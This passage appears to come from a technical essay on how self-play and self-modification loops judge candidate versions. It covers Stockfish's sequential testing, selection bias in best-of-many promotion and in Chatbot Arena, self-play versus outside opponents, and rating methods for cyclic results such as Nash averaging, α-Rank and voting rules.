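$$\text{LLR} \approx \frac{N\,(s_1-s_0)(2s-s_0-s_1)}{2\sigma^2}$$

where N is the number of games, s the candidate's average score, s<sub>0</sub> and s<sub>1</sub> the average scores under the two hypotheses, and σ² the variance per game after pairing. In the February test, the candidate averaged 0.50221 over 89,472 games, the hypotheses were 0.5 and 0.50148, and the variance was 0.0663. The formula gives 2.94, the value at which Fishtest stopped. The change then passed the long test after another 95,880 games.

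Clear gains take far fewer games. A change in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251228-1359* (2025) passed its first test after 14,992 games, while a simplification in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260208-1422* (2026) needed 517,472 fast games. The simplification passed despite 304 more losses than wins because the hypotheses for simplifications allow a tiny loss of strength in return for simpler code. Many such losses could add up, which is one reason to also measure new versions against an old one from time to time.

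Requiring two passes makes false gains rare. A new feature that makes no difference at either speed has a 5 percent chance of passing the fast test and about a 1.2 percent chance of passing the long one, or about 6 in 10,000 of passing both. A feature with a small real gain, worth 1 normalised point at both speeds, passes both tests only about 9 percent of the time. The size of an accepted gain is also uncertain, because a test that ends when the results look good tends to end on a lucky streak, so Stockfish estimates the gain with a separate formula instead of using the final score.

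### The best of twenty equal candidates

The error rates so far are for one candidate, but a self-modification loop may produce dozens and promote the one with the best score. Suppose 20 candidates are all exactly as good as the incumbent, and each plays it 400 times. Each win rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed results is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the top scorer will win about 54.7 percent of its contests and appear to have gained over 30 Elo points.

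If 20 candidates are only as strong as the current player, and each has a 2 percent chance of passing AlphaGo Zero's rule, the chance that at least one passes is about one in three (1 − 0.98^20). With 100 such candidates, it rises to about 87 percent.

In practice some candidates are better than others, so picking the top scorer helps, but the real gain is smaller than the measured one. Suppose the true win rates of the 20 candidates vary around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best measured rate will then be about 55 percent, but that candidate's true rate will average only about 50.7 percent, so about six sevenths of its lead over 50 percent is luck.

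Retesting rejected changes in new combinations creates the same problem. Stockfish developers may bundle changes that narrowly failed and test them again, but only two at a time, and only if each is trivial. Ten failed changes can form 45 pairs but 1,013 bundles of two or more, so the limit gives bundles far fewer chances to pass by luck.

### Private testing in Chatbot Arena

Selection bias may also have affected Chatbot Arena, one of the best-known public rankings of language models. Visitors enter a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A Bradley–Terry fit turns the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers, and found that a few providers could test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta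 had 27 private variants in the arena in one month before the release of Llama 4.

If 27 variants were equally good and had received equal numbers of votes, the highest-scoring one would on average score about two standard errors above its true rating. The actual bias depends on how much the variants differed in true quality and on whether the published rating includes the votes the provider used to choose the variant. A rating based only on later votes would not have this bias.

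Singh and colleagues also found that models competed in unequal numbers of contests. On some days, models from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34 percent of contests, about ten times the maximum for providers such as Allen AI. More contests mean smaller rating errors for those models and more data for their makers. In a controlled experiment, increasing the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test set, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The arena had also silently retired 205 of the 243 models, which can make the Bradley–Terry ratings less reliable.

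In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena denied that it favoured large companies. It said that any provider could submit as many public and private variants as its capacity allowed, and that larger companies submitted more because they developed more. It had helped Cohere, which employs several of the paper's authors, test nine unreleased models since January 2025. By its count, this was two to three times as many as for companies such as xAI or OpenAI. LMArena also disputed the claim that it had not stated its policy.

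Equal access would address the complaint about favouritism but wouldn't remove selection bias. If every provider published the best of 27 results, every rating would be too high. Providers that tested fewer variants would still be at a disadvantage. The paper discloses that Cohere has a stake in the ranking, which is a reason to check its account of the policy, but picking the best of many results inflates ratings whether or not that account is accurate.

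In December 2024, before the paper appeared but after the researchers had asked about unequal sampling, the arena publicly committed to a consistent sampling rate. Singh and colleagues report that disparities continued. They recommend permanently publishing every score, including those of private variants, and setting a public limit on private tests, such as three variants at a time. An automated loop can easily follow the first recommendation by logging every candidate it tests, so that anyone reading the winner's score knows how many others it beat.

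### Spending contests where they matter

The simplest remedy for selection bias is to give the winner a new set of contests and ignore its old score. If the best of the 20 equal candidates plays another 400 games, its expected score drops to 50 percent and its chance of passing AlphaGo Zero's rule to about 2 percent. The first stage took 8,000 games, so the extra match adds only 5 percent more games.

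A stricter threshold needs no extra games but rejects more real improvements. With 20 candidates, requiring 232 wins out of 400 instead of 221 cuts the chance of any false promotion from about one third to less than 2 percent. But a candidate that is 35 Elo points stronger passes about 12 percent of the time, down from 48 percent.

Giving every candidate the same number of games is wasteful because many fall out of contention early. Methods for best-arm identification give more games to the leading candidates. One such method, successive halving, divides 1,600 games among all 20 candidates, then another 1,600 among the best ten, and does the same for the best five, three and two. The total is still 8,000 games, but each finalist plays almost 1,900 instead of 400, so its standard error is about 1.1 points instead of 2.5. The Darwin Gödel Machine's staged tests work in a similar way.

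Duelling-bandit methods extend this idea to contests between the candidates themselves. A typical method keeps a win rate and a margin of error for every pair. It drops a candidate whose win rate against some rival is below 50 percent by more than the margin, then runs the next contest between two candidates whose order is still uncertain. For example, a candidate that has won 15 of 50 contests against a rival has a win rate of 30 percent, with a two-standard-error margin of 13 points. That would exclude it if this were the only comparison, but the margins have to be wider when there are many pairs and a check after every contest. Many of these methods also assume that one candidate beats every other more than half the time, which may not be true when results form a cycle.

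Singh and colleagues recommend a related approach for Chatbot Arena, one that the arena's organisers had proposed earlier. It gives more contests to pairs with few votes or highly variable results. Giving every pair the same number of contests instead suits a study of how particular versions match up. Ding (2026) does this in *ShuttleArena*, a badminton simulator, where each saved version of a player meets 30 opponents for 200 rallies each. A single pairing has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, while a version's average over all 6,000 rallies has one of about 0.65. The average is therefore precise enough to compare versions a few points apart, but the individual pairings are not.

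Concentrating contests on the leading candidates makes the best one more likely to win, but the winner's score is still too high on average, because lucky candidates survive the early rounds more often. The final match against the incumbent should therefore count only new contests.

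## Does beating the previous version mean being stronger in general?

With enough games, builders can be almost certain that a candidate beats the incumbent. But the incumbent is only one opponent, and usually a near-copy of the candidate. How far the result extends to other opponents depends on the game, how similar the two versions are, and the match conditions.

### When any opponent will do

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, describe the most favourable case. Every version v has a fixed strength f(v), and the result of v against w is the difference between their strengths:

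$$\phi(v, w) = f(v) - f(w)$$

A positive φ means v wins. Changing the opponent shifts every candidate's result by the same amount, so the same candidate comes first against any opponent. In such a game, a version that beats its predecessor also does better than its predecessor against every other opponent.

The Elo model uses an S-shaped curve to convert the rating difference between two players into a probability of winning. Because the curve always rises, the best candidate is the same against every opponent, but identifying it takes far fewer games against some opponents than others. Against an equal opponent, two candidates 20 Elo points apart differ by almost 3 percentage points in expected score. Against an opponent 800 points weaker, both win about 99 percent of their games, and the difference shrinks to 0.1 percentage points. Telling them apart then takes about 25 times as many games.

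Self-play training assumes that a version that beats the latest one will also beat all earlier ones. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric two-player game of this kind is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and note that few games are purely one or the other. Evaluators therefore have to measure, for each game, how well a win over the predecessor predicts general strength.

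### Self-taught programs against outsiders

AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go entirely by playing itself, starting from random moves. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports matches between the trained programs and outside opponents. In chess, AlphaZero beat the 2016 version of Stockfish in 155 of 1,000 games, lost six and drew the rest, a lead of about 52 Elo points. It won 91.2 percent of its games against the shogi program Elmo, a lead of about 400 points.

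AlphaZero's matches against Stockfish and Elmo are better evidence of general strength than its win over AlphaGo Zero, which was also self-taught. Programmers had written the rules that Stockfish and Elmo used to judge positions, so these programs were unlikely to share AlphaZero's faults. AlphaZero also won the chess matches that Silver and colleagues started from positions it had not chosen, which came from common human openings and the openings of a computer championship.

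The size of AlphaZero's advantage is less certain than the fact that it was stronger, because it ran on specialised chips while its opponents in chess and shogi ran on ordinary processors. The matches also tested only the end of training. They show that a long series of gains in self-play made AlphaZero stronger against other programs, but some of the individual steps may not have improved its play against them at all.

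Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, checked whether his results depended on the pool. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two sides of a board, and saved 2,800 versions during training. Each version played 1,024 games against every other version trained on the same board size. Over the range where training improved play, each tenfold increase in computing power added about 500 Elo points.

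Elo ratings assume transitive results, so the mixture of opponents might have produced this pattern. To check, Jones rated every version again using 64,000 games against a single top-rated version. The pattern kept the same form but was noisier, and the gain per tenfold increase in computing power rose from 510 to 600 points. By the Elo formula, a version with twice its opponent's computing power would win about 71 percent of games if the gain were 510 points and 74 percent if it were 600. Jones gives two thirds, which would correspond to only 400 points per tenfold increase.

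This check works poorly for the weakest versions. On the largest board, random play is about 2,000 points below perfect play, which means it wins one game in 100,000 (Jones writes one in a million). A random player would on average win less than one of its 64,000 games, which is too few wins to rate it.

The top-rated version also came from the same family as the others and might have shared their faults. Jones's matches against MoHex, a separate program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, avoid this problem. His best versions roughly matched MoHex over 128 games, so self-play had produced near-perfect play on small boards.

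### What chess programmers report

Chess engine developers usually test a change by playing the new version against the old one. Many also run a gauntlet, a series of matches against other people's engines. Several developers on TalkChess, a forum for engine developers, report that the two tests disagree. Their posts are personal testimony, mostly without game records, so they are weak evidence of how common or large the disagreements are.

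The usual complaint about self-play is that it exaggerates gains. In Jouni's thread *Do You need more than 1000 games really?*, Marcel Vanthoor explains that the newer engine repeatedly uses an advantage the older one lacks. He recommends playing against other engines to measure the real gain in competition.

Some developers report changes that won in self-play but failed against other engines. In *SPRT question*, Fabio Gobbato says he tuned a setting that controls how readily his engine's search skips unpromising moves. A lower value did better in self-play but was no good against other engines. "bob", who wrote the engine Crafty, found that several rules for searching critical moves more deeply looked like improvements in self-play but not in his gauntlet, a set of matches against other engines. Ferdy, in the same discussion, finds self-play useful for small steps but recommends a gauntlet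 after four or more successful changes.

Uri Blass was not convinced, saying he had never seen a practical case of a change that helped in self-play but hurt against other engines. He asked for two versions of Crafty that showed this, with enough games to rule out chance. Bob replied that he had given some specifics in another thread and that he never released noisy data.

Blass also argued that when self-play shows a gain and the gauntlet shows no significant difference, the self-play result is more credible. The calculation supports this. Every game in a direct match measures the difference between the two versions, whereas in a gauntlet each version plays its own games and the errors of both results add up. A gauntlet therefore needs about four times as many games for the same precision. A gain of 10 Elo points reaches two standard errors after about 4,800 decisive games in a direct match,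 but only after about 19,000 in a gauntlet. If the gain against outsiders is only 5 points, the gauntlet needs about 77,000 games. A gauntlet of a few thousand games would miss most such gains.

In CRoberson's thread *Issue with self play testing*, the developer of the Andscacs engine says that for a month he tested every change against both his previous version and Stockfish. Changes were often good against one and bad against the other. But if a change's true gain is one standard error in each test, the two tests will disagree about whether it helps about 27 percent of the time. Chance could therefore also explain some of these disagreements, and without game counts we can't tell how many.

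### Shared blind spots

There is still good reason to expect self-play to exaggerate gains in general strength. For example, a candidate might be identical to the incumbent except that it has learned an endgame the incumbent plays badly. If this endgame arises in 10 percent of their games, and the candidate wins 80 percent of those and half of the rest, it scores 53 percent overall, a lead of 21 Elo points.

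An outside engine has different strengths and weaknesses, so other differences decide more of the games before the endgame arises. If the endgame arises in only 4 percent of games and the skill helps as much each time, the candidate scores 1.2 percentage points (about 8 Elo points) more than the incumbent would have, instead of 3. The candidate is better, but the match against its near-copy made the gain look more than twice as large.

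Faults that both versions share don't affect the result. If neither version ever attacks the king in a certain way, neither loses to such an attack, however poor its defence. A candidate that dropped a check for this attack could search slightly faster and so beat the incumbent, but it would lose more often to engines that attack this way. Such a change could produce the reversals that Gobbato and bob describe.

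A match against the previous version can also understate an improvement. CRoberson changed his engine Ares to be better at both launching and resisting a certain king attack, and the new version gained 28 Elo points over the old one. The old version had never attacked in that way, so the match tested the new attack but not the new defence. He thinks the full gain may be twice as large, though another author replies that self-play typically overestimates gains.

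The poster wgarvin suggested in *SPRT question* that shared blind spots matter most in weak engines because strong ones have fewer major faults left. He called this speculation, but it fits the measurements for Stockfish.

### Stockfish's gains on outside rating lists

Stockfish's developers have played their own releases against one another in a round robin, with five seconds per side plus a twentieth of a second per move. The Computer Chess Index (2026) has rated the same releases independently in slightly slower games. Both used a book of eight-move openings, and the gains in Elo points were as follows:

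| Releases | Stockfish-only round robin | Computer Chess Index |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 9 | 40 | 51 |
| 9 to 10 | 56 | 46 |
| 10 to 11 | 24 | 29 |
| 11 to 12 | 174 | 168 |
| 12 to 13 | 65 | 37 |
| 13 to 14 | 67 | 46 |
| 14 to 15 | 42 | 52 |
| Total | 468 | 429 |

The outside list shows 92 percent of the total gain the developers measured, and its slower games may explain some of the difference. The largest step, to version 12, came with a neural network for judging positions and was almost the same size in both sets of ratings. The developers give an error of about 4 points for each rating. The index gives no error bars, so the differences at single steps may be noise. It also doesn't name the opponents, so part of the agreement may come from games between Stockfish versions. Still, if self-play had made Stockfish's gains look twice as large, the totals would be much further apart.

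The choice of openings made a bigger difference than the choice of opponents. With two other opening books, the same round robin put the total gain from version 8 to version 15 at 532 and 564 points. A later comparison of versions 14 and 17 shows the effect more clearly. The long games in this table had 60 seconds per side plus 0.6 seconds per move, and the short ones about a sixth or less of that:

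| Lead of version 17 over version 14 | Short games | Long games |
|---|---|---|
| Direct match, unbalanced openings | 165 | 164 |
| Direct match, three-move openings | 108 | 72 |
| Computer Chess Index, eight-move openings | 113 | 61 |

Each direct match had 71,680 games, so chance accounts for little more than one Elo point of these leads. With ordinary openings, the direct match and the outside list give nearly the same lead. With unbalanced openings, which give one side a clear advantage, the lead is one and a half times as large in short games and more than twice as large in long ones. Unbalanced openings lead to fewer draws, and draws shrink Elo differences. Stockfish's FAQ calls the opening book an important factor in a measured Elo difference.

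This goes a long way towards explaining why some announced gains seem to vanish. The developers announced up to 50 points for Stockfish 16 over version 15, up to 27 for Stockfish 16.1 over version 16, and up to 46 for Stockfish 17 over version 16. The Computer Chess Index and another outside list, Chessengeria's *Mac Chess Engines Rating List* (2024), give these gains:

| Releases | Announced | Index, short games | Index, long games | Chessengeria |
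|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 16 | up to 50 | 54 | 2 | 27 |
| 16 to 16.1 | up to 27 | −2 | 7 | 43 |
| 16 to 17 | up to 46 | 7 | 10 | 50 |

The two lists differ from each other as much as from the announcements, and neither gives error bars, so they can't be used to determine whether any one of these gains carried over.

A Lichess forum user pointed out that version 16.1 was rated slightly below version 16 on CCRL, a list based on games between different engines. Someone replied that a 3-point gap with 17-point error bars means almost nothing. If each rating has an error of 17 points, the gap has an error of about 24. The 3-point deficit therefore doesn't show a decline, but it is hard to reconcile with a 27-point gain under CCRL's conditions.

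The announced figure probably came from tests under different conditions. According to another Lichess post, the developers measure progress from unbalanced openings because it no longer shows up with balanced ones, like CCRL's. If unbalanced openings widened this gap as much as they widened the one between versions 14 and 17, a 27-point gain would be only 12 to 18 points on CCRL, which is within the margin of error.

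Two other lists support this explanation. SCCT (2026) rates mainly Stockfish releases, so unfamiliar opponents can't explain why it puts version 18 only 3 points above version 17, with an error of 5 on each rating. In *Sudden SF progress!*, Ozymandias complained that Stockfish had gained only 5 points in the six months after version 16. Stefan Pohl replied that a recent build was 38 points ahead on his own list of leading engines. His list uses unbalanced openings and scores each pair of games as one result, so the two numbers are on different scales.

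### Faster or slower games

The time allowed for search can change which version wins. Extra speed, for example, helps less when both sides already have time to search deeply. Stockfish's developers tested this by running one copy of the engine faster than the other. For small speed-ups, each 1 percent added about 2.10 Elo points at Fishtest's fast setting, but only 1.43 at its long one.

Speed therefore matters more in short tests than in long ones. Suppose a candidate judges positions better, which gains it 3.5 points in both short and long games, but runs 2 percent slower. The slowdown loses it 4.2 points in short games, leaving it 0.7 behind, and 2.9 points in long games, leaving it 0.6 ahead. The short test would reject this candidate and the long test would accept it, and both results would be correct for their own conditions. This is a good reason for Fishtest to require candidates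 to pass both tests.

A smaller Elo lead in slower games doesn't always mean the advantage has shrunk. With the three-move openings, version 17's lead over version 14 fell from 108 points in short games to 72 in long ones, but the number of game pairs it won for each pair it lost rose from 31 to 103. The Elo lead fell because the share of tied pairs rose from 45 to 62 percent. Version 14 needed about six times as much time as version 17 to match it in short games, and in long games even eight times as much wasn't enough.

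Agents that do tasks face similar limits on time, model calls and output length. A harness that checks its work twice may lose to the incumbent under tight limits and win under generous ones. Builders should therefore run the contest under the limits the agent will face in use.

### When a head-to-head win is good evidence

A win over the incumbent is the best evidence of general strength when the change matters in nearly every contest, as with a general speed-up, which helps in all positions and against all opponents. In CRoberson's thread, an engine author who posts as Evert similarly says that self-play works fairly well for adjusting the weights of features an engine already has, but that finding out what it lacks requires playing other engines. A change aimed at one kind of position, or at a known weakness of the incumbent, therefore needs testing against other opponents more than a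 speed-up does.

A large gain over the previous version is also better evidence of general strength than a small one. Stockfish 12 led version 11 by 174 points, and even half that gain against other engines would have been a big improvement. A lead of 2 or 3 points could vanish or reverse with a different opening book or time limit. But running a gauntlet for every small change would take too many games, so Ferdy's advice to run one after several promotions makes sense. By then the combined gain should be large enough to measure, and if the gauntlet doesn't show it, the builders have only a few changes to re-examine.

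Stockfish's developers leave testing against outside opponents to the rating lists. In Lichess' *Quick question*, a user asked whether they had tested version 16.1 against older versions, to rule out gains that only worked against its predecessor. The answer was that they test each change against the latest development version and each release against the last full one. That is reasonable for an engine with many independent rating lists and a record of gains that mostly carry over. A new self-modifying agent has no such lists or record, so its builders must supply the outside opponents or tasks themselves.

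The outside opponents should be close to the candidate in strength, so that the games are informative, but different in origin, so that they don't share its faults. Two harnesses running on the same language model will both tend to fail where the model fails, so neither can gain an advantage there. Chess developers can easily find suitable opponents because many people have built strong engines independently. For other systems, tasks from a source not used in the search can serve the same purpose, as Polyglot did for the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench agent.

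Even a real gain may shrink as the rest of the system changes. Stockfish can look up perfect play for endgames with few pieces in precomputed tables. In short games, the developers found that these tables added 16 Elo points to version 11 but only 3 to version 15. A component that helped beat an early version may therefore add little several versions later. Builders can test this by playing the current version with and without it.

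## What happens when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A?

A candidate can beat the incumbent by a wide margin and still leave the system no stronger than it was a few promotions earlier. Suppose A wins 70 percent of its contests against B, B wins 70 percent against C, and C wins 70 percent against A. A loop that starts with C and promotes whatever beats the incumbent replaces C with B, then B with A. If a later edit recreates C, or something that plays like it, that candidate replaces A.

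A 70 percent win rate corresponds to a lead of 147 Elo points, so the loop's log shows a gain of 441 points after three promotions, even though the incumbent is again the version the loop started with. More games would only confirm the wins, because none of them was luck. A match between A and the retired C would have exposed the problem before the second promotion, but a loop that tests candidates only against the incumbent never runs that match.

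### Why one rating cannot represent a cycle

To predict all three results, A's rating would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible. Balduzzi and colleagues give the exact condition in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. If p<sub>AB</sub> is the probability that A beats B, Elo ratings can reproduce the results only if, for every three versions,

$$\ln\frac{p_{AB}}{p_{BA}} + \ln\frac{p_{BC}}{p_{CB}} + \ln\frac{p_{CA}}{p_{AC}} = 0$$

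In the example, each of the three terms is 0.847, so the sum is 2.54, or 441 points on the Elo scale. The progress recorded in the loop's log is exactly the part of the results that ratings cannot represent.

A Bradley–Terry fit chooses ratings that make each version's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Here every version wins half its contests, so all three get the same rating, as three identical versions would, and the predicted win rate for every pair is 50 percent.

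Balduzzi and colleagues also propose a multidimensional Elo that can represent cycles. Each version i has a rating r<sub>i</sub> and two further coordinates, x<sub>i</sub> and y<sub>i</sub>, and the predicted log-odds that i beats j are

$$r_i - r_j + (x_i y_j - y_i x_j)$$

If A, B and C have equal ratings and their coordinates lie 120 degrees apart on a circle of radius 0.99, the formula gives each of the three wins a probability of 70 percent. It predicts the contests correctly, but the equal ratings don't help a builder decide which version to promote.

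Adding a copy of B to the pool is enough to make A the leader, because A then has two opponents it usually beats and C has two it usually loses to. The average scores become 56.7 percent for A, 50 percent for B and 43.3 percent for C. A Bradley–Terry fit puts A 70 points above C and predicts that A will win 60 percent of their contests, although C actually wins 70 percent of them. With ten copies of B, the gap grows to about 218 points and the prediction to 78 percent.

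### Does Elo handle cycles in RoboPhD?

Borthwick and colleagues write that Elo "naturally accommodates rock-paper-scissors dynamics". In their example, agent A beats B on one sample of questions, B beats C on another, and C beats A on a third. If all three agents start at 1500 and play in that order, with RoboPhD's K of 32, they finish at 1498.5, 1500.7 and 1500.8. Three equal agents that traded the same wins by luck would finish with the same ratings, so Elo averages over the cycle and the ratings don't reveal it.

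Cyclic results don't stop the ratings from being calculated, and one loss doesn't eliminate an agent. The ratings help fill one place in each round, so a rival that beats the current winner may get another chance.

RoboPhD's agents can't form a cycle within a single round, because the program ranks all three by their accuracy on the same questions. A cycle across rounds may be due to chance. If three agents are equally good and each pair is compared on a separate sample of questions, with no draws, the results form a cycle one time in four.

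A cycle can also arise when different agents do best on different samples. Suppose the agents rank A, B, C on a third of samples, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two thirds of samples. Their average accuracies can't form a cycle. If A leads by more on its good samples than B and C do on theirs, A has the highest average even though all three are tied on wins. This cycle comes from turning scores into wins, so RoboPhD could avoid it by keeping the margins. That wouldn't work for programs that play each other directly, because a Go program has no score apart from its results against opponents.

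### Results that are transitive but not additive

Elo can rank versions wrongly even when there is no cycle. It assumes that results are additive, meaning that the log-odds of A beating B and of B beating C add up to the log-odds of A beating C. If A beats B and B beats C 70 percent of the time each, the assumption implies that A beats C 84 percent of the time. If A beats C only 60 percent of the time, the results are still transitive, because A wins more than half its contests against C, but they aren't additive.

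*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) describes three players whom a Bradley–Terry fit can rank in the wrong order. Suppose the first player wins 55 percent of its games against each of the others, and the second wins 95 percent of its games against the third. Over 100 games per pairing, the first player wins 110 games and the second wins 140. The fit therefore puts the second player 77 points ahead and predicts that it will beat the first 61 percent of the time, although it wins only 45 percent of those games. If the first player's win rates stay at 55 percent, the fit ranks the second player above the first whenever the second beats the third more than 65 percent of the time.

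A builder who expects many weak opponents might still prefer the second player. But the choice then depends on which players are in the pool, and a single very weak old version can put the wrong candidate first in a head-to-head ranking.

The earlier example from Lanctot and colleagues, in which ten copies of B made A's advantage over C look smaller than it was, is also transitive but not additive. With one copy of B, a fit predicts that A will beat C 78 percent of the time, but the true rate is 90 percent. With more copies of B, the prediction falls towards 57 percent, the rate implied by the two close pairings (A against B and B against C) alone.

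Bertrand and colleagues replace the rating with two numbers per player, u and v, which place each player at a point on a plane. They set the log-odds that i beats j to u<sub>i</sub>v<sub>j</sub> − v<sub>i</sub>u<sub>j</sub>. The results are cyclic if the points surround the origin, as A, B and C do on their circle, and transitive if the origin lies outside the shape the points form. Bertrand and colleagues prove that any table of results is a sum of such patterns and that at most one of them is transitive. A builder can look at the largest pattern to see whether a pool is mainly ordered or mainly cyclic. This method also ranks their three players correctly.

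### How common are cycles?

Balduzzi and colleagues report a cycle among three Go programs. A version of AlphaGo that used a value network, which estimates who is winning, beat a version that used a policy network, which suggests moves, in 70 percent of games. The policy version beat Zen, a separate program, every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60 percent of games. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, while multidimensional Elo gave the right one in all three. The weakest evidence for the cycle is Zen's 60 percent, which would be only two standard errors above an even result if it came from 100 games.

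In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that a game's possible strategies generally form the shape of a spinning top, where height is strength and width is the number of cycles at that strength. Cycles are most numerous among strategies of middling strength and become fewer towards the weakest and the strongest.

Cycles should be rarer among the strongest players of chess or Go. Every member of a cycle loses to some other member more often than it wins. If opponents swap colours, a perfect player never does worse than even, so it can't belong to a cycle. Nearly perfect players have few weaknesses for a particular rival to exploit. Mediocre players can be good and bad at many different things, which leaves more room for cycles than there is among very weak players, who lose to almost everyone.

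At first, evidence for the pattern came from artificial players, such as search programs set to different depths and agents saved during the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang looked for it in human games in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021). They collected over a billion game records from two chess sites, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server, and sampled 120,000 Lichess games per month.

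Sanjaya and colleagues grouped chess players by rating, averaged the results between each pair of groups across games as White and as Black, and counted the cycles of three groups. The count peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700 and was lower above and below that range. The same peak appeared in every year of Lichess data from 2013 to 2020 and in the 2019 data from the other site.

These cycles are between rating groups, so they don't show how often three individual players beat one another in a circle. The count also ignores margins, so a group that scores 50.1 percent against another counts as beating it. Chance can easily produce cycles among groups that are nearly equal. Where two groups had no recorded games, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the score that Elo predicts, and Elo's predictions can't form a cycle. These gaps are most likely at the top and bottom ratings, where few people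 play, so filling them in may cause some of the narrowing.

Bertrand and colleagues cite reports of cycles in StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II, but find that results between many players are still transitive. Both can be true because a game can allow a huge number of cycles even if few occur among the players tested.

The "top" of the spinning top means near-perfect play, not first place in the pool, so the best of 30 mediocre agents in a self-modification loop may well belong to a cycle. The argument about perfect players also fails for games with simultaneous moves or hidden information. In rock-paper-scissors, every fixed choice loses to another, and opponents can exploit any player who doesn't choose uniformly at random.

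### Nash averaging

A single rating can't represent cycles, so Balduzzi and colleagues rank versions using a second game based on the tournament results. Two imaginary players each choose either one version or a mixture, which gives each version a probability of being fielded. The ranking uses a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone. Because both players have the same options, both can use the same mixture, one that no version beats on average. If several mixtures qualify, Balduzzi and colleagues use the most evenly spread one. Each version's score, called its Nash average, is its expected log-odds of winning against that mixture.

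For A, B and C the mixture is one third of each, and all three versions score zero. Adding duplicates doesn't raise any version's score. If the pool gains a copy of B, the two copies share B's third and every score stays at zero. When one version beats all the others, the mixture contains only that version.

The method needs reliable results for every pair, so it requires a full round robin. Finding an equilibrium takes little compute by comparison, because standard linear programming can solve a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss.

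The more serious drawback is that a tiny change in the data can change the ranking. Suppose C beats A only 51 percent of the time, while A still beats B and B still beats C 70 percent of the time. The cycle remains, so the mixture is about 49 percent A, 2 percent B and 49 percent C, and all three versions still tie. If C's win rate against A falls to 49 percent, A wins outright. Without draws, it takes about 10,000 games for a win rate 1 point away from 50 percent to differ from it by two standard errors. Most builders would choose A in both cases, since it beats B easily and at worst loses narrowly to C.

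Nash averaging can also compare agents on tasks. One imaginary player chooses agents, and the other chooses the tasks those agents find hardest. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to 20 agents on 54 Atari games and found that humans tied with the best programs. They suggest that programs had seemed better than humans because the set contained too many games that suit programs.

Lanctot and colleagues object that this procedure can put all the weight on a few tasks. It also requires scores on a common scale, and its results can change considerably depending on which agents are included. Balduzzi and colleagues accept that users may have good reason to disagree with the weights. A company whose coding agent mostly fixes small bugs would not want its choice of version to depend on a few obscure problems.

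### α-Rank

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) ranks versions by how they would replace one another over time. In the simplest case, every member of an imagined population uses the same version. Occasionally one member switches to a version chosen at random, which either spreads to the whole population or dies out. A version's score is the share of time the population spends using it in the long run. The parameter α controls how strongly a better result improves the new version's chance of spreading.

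When α is very large, a newcomer takes over if it beats the current version and dies out if it loses. This is the promotion loop from the start of the section, with challengers drawn at random. In the cycle, the loop never settles and spends a third of the time on each version. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a paper on a software library for games research, presents α-Rank's ability to rank agents in games such as rock-paper-scissors as an advantage over Elo. Both methods produce a tie in an even cycle, though α-Rank also shows which version replaces which.

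It doesn't solve the problem of duplicates. With two copies of B in the pool, two of C's three possible challengers beat it, so C loses its place sooner than it would with one copy. The population spends 40 percent of the time on A, 20 percent on C and 20 percent on each copy of B. A comes first for the same reason as under Elo.

Omidshafiei and colleagues note that the calculation stays manageable in games with many players, where finding a Nash equilibrium can be intractable, but this matters little for contests between two versions. The builder must also choose α. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) points out that the link to the method's underlying theory holds only as α approaches infinity. In that limit, however, a 51 percent win rate counts as much as a 90 percent one, so small errors in the results can change the ranking. *OpenSpiel* suggests trying a range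 of α values.

### Voting rules

Lanctot and colleagues treat each task or game as a voter that ranks the versions, then find a winner using social choice theory, the study of how to combine votes. Builders can give important tasks extra votes.

Ranking rules guarantee different properties. A Condorcet-consistent rule always picks the version that beats every other head to head, called the Condorcet winner, if one exists. Under a clone-consistent rule, adding near-duplicates doesn't change the ranking. Under a population-consistent rule, a version that wins on two separate sets of tasks also wins on the combined set.

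Lanctot and colleagues illustrate the conflict with three agents in a pentathlon. C finishes ahead of A in three of the five events and ahead of B in three, so C is the Condorcet winner. A finishes ahead of B in four. A and C therefore have six pairwise wins each, and both Elo and the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, rate them equally. No rule that always returns a definite result, rather than probabilities, is both Condorcet-consistent and population-consistent.

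Copeland's rule ranks versions by how many rivals each one beats. In the cycle, each version beats one rival, so all three tie, but adding a copy of B gives A two wins and puts it first. Ranked pairs avoids this because it is clone-consistent. It goes through the pairwise results from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. If C beats A 60 percent of the time and the other two margins are larger, the rule accepts A over B and B over C, rejects C over A, and ranks the versions A, B, C.

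Schulze's method gives the same order by comparing the weakest links in chains of victories. The chain from A through B to C has 70 percent at every link, while C's only route to A is its 60 percent win, so A ranks above C. Both methods are fast, with running time that grows as the cube of the number of versions. The Kemeny–Young method looks for the order that contradicts the fewest votes, and its running time grows with the number of possible orders, which is more than 10<sup>35</sup> for 32 versions.

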